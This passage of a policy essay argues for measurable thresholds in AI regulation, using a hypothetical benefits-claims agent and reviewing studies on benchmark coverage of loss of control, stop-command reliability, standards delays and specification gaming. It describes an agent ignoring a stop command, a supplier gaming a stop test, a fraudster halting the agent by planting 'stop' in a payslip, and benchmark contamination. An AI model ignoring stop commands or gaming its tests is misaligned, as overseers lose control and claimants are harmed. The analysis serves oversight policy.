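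The need for compromise probably explains some of the vagueness in the OECD and UNESCO texts, but it does not seem to be the main cause. The US Defense Department gave no figures in its 2020 principles, although it issued them to its own staff and did not have to win over another government. States can also agree on numbers when they regulate one kind of machine on one kind of road. The UN regulation on automated driving, which 57 parties have joined, sets a ten-second wait and a normal limit on braking.

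A literature review, *Ethics of AI* (2021), adds that the policymakers who draft principles may not understand how developers build AI systems. That can't fully explain the missing thresholds either, because the Defense Innovation Board discussed test methods at length and still proposed none.

### Thresholds as value judgements

Setting a threshold means judging which harms are acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold. Each choice favours some people's interests over others'.

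Suppose the benefits agent has a lenient and a strict setting, and 9,000 of 10,000 applicants are eligible. On the lenient setting it wrongly refuses 90 eligible people and pays 150 ineligible ones. On the strict setting it wrongly refuses 180 and pays 40. The strict setting is more accurate, with 220 errors against 240. But if a wrongful refusal is $w$ times as bad as a wrongful payment, the lenient setting does less harm whenever

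$$90w + 150 < 180w + 40$$

which means whenever $w$ is above 1.22. Anyone who thinks that refusing a disabled person's rent money is even a quarter worse than overpaying someone should prefer the less accurate setting.

Comparing an AI system with people doesn't by itself set a threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the system should match the average person or the best one, and whether it must outperform people on every metric. In their example, software that detects skin cancer should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Similarly, a benefits agent that drafts decisions could have a lower threshold than one that pays claims by itself, provided that caseworkers actually catch its errors.

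Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across all the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which is why the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. EU legislators also write product laws this way on purpose, stating the result a product must achieve and leaving the technical details to standards. The wording is still supposed to be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance without a standard, which is much harder for AI than for lifts or machinery.

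The range of uses best explains why texts that cover everything from exam grading to border checks lack measurable thresholds. It is a weaker reason for a social affairs ministry to leave thresholds out of a rule that covers only benefits agents.

Governments do write some numbers into AI rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations used to train a model in President Biden's executive order and $10^{25}$ in the EU's AI Act. These thresholds determine which models get extra scrutiny, not how well a model must perform. They are a compromise between the risk legislators care about and what can be measured.

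### Tests that measure something else

A number is of little use if the test behind it measures the wrong property. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well common benchmarks match the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that developers should assess. The study used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of which leading developers use in their published reports. Experts classified 597 questions by hand, and the language model that best matched their classifications then classified the whole collection.

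On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. A question could count towards both. Only 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent of the collection, related to loss of control.

| Part of "loss of control" | Questions |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
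| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the 0.4 per cent figure overstates the coverage. All but 31 of the 813 misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. An AI agent that handles benefits claims could answer all of those correctly and still ignore a stop command. The other 31 questions make up about one in 6,300 of the total.

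Many benchmark questions test reliability, but there is no consistent definition of it. One benchmark measures it as steady performance on hard problems, another as even performance across school and university subjects. Prandi and colleagues found no systematic test of whether a model gives the same answer when asked again later, handles small changes in the input or keeps performing as tasks become more complex. A threshold of 90 per cent on either benchmark would therefore provide little evidence that a claimant who reapplied would get the same decision.

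The study's benchmarks use written questions with fixed answers, which can't show whether an agent stops, so a low count was likely. The study also left out confidential tests by outside evaluators. The number of questions is a poor measure of quality, since an agency would learn more from 100 well-designed stop trials than from 10,000 exam questions. Researchers have since run thousands of stop trials on language models, so suitable tests now exist, but a legislator would still have to choose the pass mark.

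Work on the rest of the AI Act has found similar gaps. COMPL-AI, a project by ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, derived 18 technical requirements from the Act's principles but could link only 12 to public benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026). *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches legal requirements with ways to verify them and notes that such practical mappings are still scarce. *MARLA* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the division of labour between engineers, who design tests from what they know of the system, and lawyers, who review the requirements from the text. If every company translates the requirements into tests in its own way, the results are hard to compare.

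*Governance-as-Code* (2026) does turn the Act's duties into 43 criteria that a program can check, each with a stated threshold or proxy. In a trial on two systems, the program reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The paper describes its eight fairness measures as a minimum for what can be checked. Its thresholds rest on its own reading of the Act, which others may dispute, but stating them openly gives critics something specific to challenge.

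### Standards that arrive late

European standards bodies typically need 28.5 months to finish a standard after the Commission requests it (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, *European AI Standards*, 2025). AI models change a great deal in that time. METR's 50 per cent time horizon for the leading models rose about fivefold in the six months to February 2026, though with wide uncertainty.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure meant to produce standards faster. It skips the final vote if the public enquiry on a draft goes well, and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the faster process could undermine consensus.

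The European standard on quality management, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organises its work, not how well its system performs. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness contains "high-level horizontal requirements", according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS, which suggests that it won't set a minimum score for benefits agents.

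The risk of becoming outdated is a good reason to avoid some thresholds but not others. A score on a fixed set of questions loses its meaning once models have trained on those questions, and a list of known attacks soon becomes incomplete. A requirement that an agent stop within five seconds in 99.9 per cent of attempts doesn't become outdated when a better model appears, because the agency's need to stop the agent stays the same. Regulators can also revise a threshold, as they did when they raised the speed limit for automated driving from 60 to 130 km/h.

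### Numbers, processes or professional duties

For at least some of the Act's requirements, Kilian and colleagues prefer standards that set performance levels over standards that prescribe methods. A supplier could then meet the five-second limit in whatever way worked best. They also support standards that software can read and check, though they concede that this would require more technical experts on the committees. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and could profit from testable standards, but the argument doesn't depend on that financial interest.

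Others would base thresholds on harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI developers' safety policies, asks companies to state what probability of a given amount of damage they will accept. It gave one developer zero on this point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead, adding safeguards once a model can do certain things. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

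For the benefits agency, a limit on harm can produce the limit on failed stops. Suppose it accepts a 1 per cent chance per year that a failed stop leads to more than 100 wrong payments. It stops the agent 20 times a year and expects half of all failed stops to do that much damage. The acceptable failure rate is then

$$p = \frac{0.01}{20 \times 0.5} = 0.001$$

which is the 99.9 per cent requirement. The 1 per cent is still a value judgement, but it concerns something that claimants and politicians can understand and debate.

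Supporters of documented processes think the reasons for a threshold matter more than a shared number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to record why they chose their metrics and thresholds, and to report important metrics separately, because a combined score hides the weight given to each type of error. An assurance case could contain this record. This approach suits varied uses and lets an inspector challenge a provider's reasoning as well as its results.

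Process duties can also be easy to satisfy without improving the system. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a rule requiring developers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If the benefits agency did the same, an inspector could check in minutes that someone was named for each. The agency would know who is responsible for a faulty stop button, but it would still have to test whether the button works.

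Mittelstadt doubts that either approach will work without changes to the profession. Medicine turned its principles into practice with the help of a shared aim, a long history of norms, tested methods and legal accountability, all of which AI development lacked. Doctors have duties to their patients and can lose their licence, whereas software developers mostly answer to employers and need no licence. Mittelstadt cites a study in which a leading computing association's code of ethics had little effect on developers' decisions, and a meta-analysis which found that professional codes reduce unethical behaviour only when organisations enforce them and build them into their culture.

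Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the specific requirements derived from it. Even if everyone accepts human control, the agency still needs a separate argument for a five-second threshold. Mittelstadt's proposed remedies include independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems for the public sector.

The argument from accountability is somewhat weaker than it was in 2019, because the AI Act now provides for fines. Car regulation also shows that numerical limits can work without licensing every programmer, as long as an authority can refuse to approve the product. But approval depends on someone choosing the right limits, and professional duties would still matter for harms that the limits don't cover. An engineer who notices that the agent underpays disabled claimants may need protection to report it, even if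 the agent passes every test.

### When the target is published

Once a score decides whether a product may be sold, suppliers have a reason to improve the score by any means. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, which makes it hard to tell how far its scores on them reflect ability rather than preparation. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses its title phrase for systems that do well on a specified metric at the expense of the wider goal. It criticises the AI Act for treating a system that meets the specification as compliant, without considering how changes made to meet it affect the rest of the system.

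A supplier could, for example, train the benefits agent to halt whenever it reads the word "stop". The agent would obey every typed command in the test, but a fraudster could also halt it by writing the word in a payslip.

The agency can reduce this risk by publishing the limit but keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly. It can also pair indicators where improving one can worsen the other, such as the share of genuine commands obeyed and the share of planted ones ignored. Drills on the live service would show whether the test results hold in use. Prandi and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers and monitoring in operation.

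Gaming is also less of a problem when the indicator closely matches the property. If a supplier makes the button work at every randomly chosen moment in a realistic test, the agency gets what it wanted. Omitting the threshold doesn't prevent gaming, since a supplier that chooses its own metric can pick the one that makes its product look best.

### Who may choose the number?

If thresholds are value judgements, it matters who makes them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret human rights law, though it based this on limited public information. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) also raises a constitutional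 problem, because EU case law restricts how far the Commission can delegate discretionary powers to private bodies.

Another concern is that large companies dominate the standards committees, according to Kilian and colleagues, with major American technology and consulting firms often making up the majority of participants. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the committee on AI doesn't publish its membership or minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in November.

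Doubts about the democratic legitimacy of standards bodies may help explain why measurable thresholds are rare. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that, partly because of these doubts, standards bodies confine ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports that set no requirements. Committees that avoid value choices will also tend to avoid setting thresholds.

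Defenders of the system reply that the committees don't have final authority. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission will review the substance of each standard before giving it legal effect. *It's complicated* (2025) adds that committees have considerable discretion but must stay within the law. Companies may also ignore a standard and prove compliance another way. But a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities may distrust one that doesn't follow it.

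A standards committee's lack of a mandate is a good argument against letting it choose the threshold, but not against having a threshold. Without a public one, the supplier chooses, and it has even less of a mandate. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 offers an alternative by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A social affairs ministry could likewise consult claimants, set the five-second limit by regulation and ask a standards committee only how to measure it. The measurement method would still need some public scrutiny, because a test that started the clock when the agent received the command, instead of when the supervisor pressed the button, would miss any delay in between.
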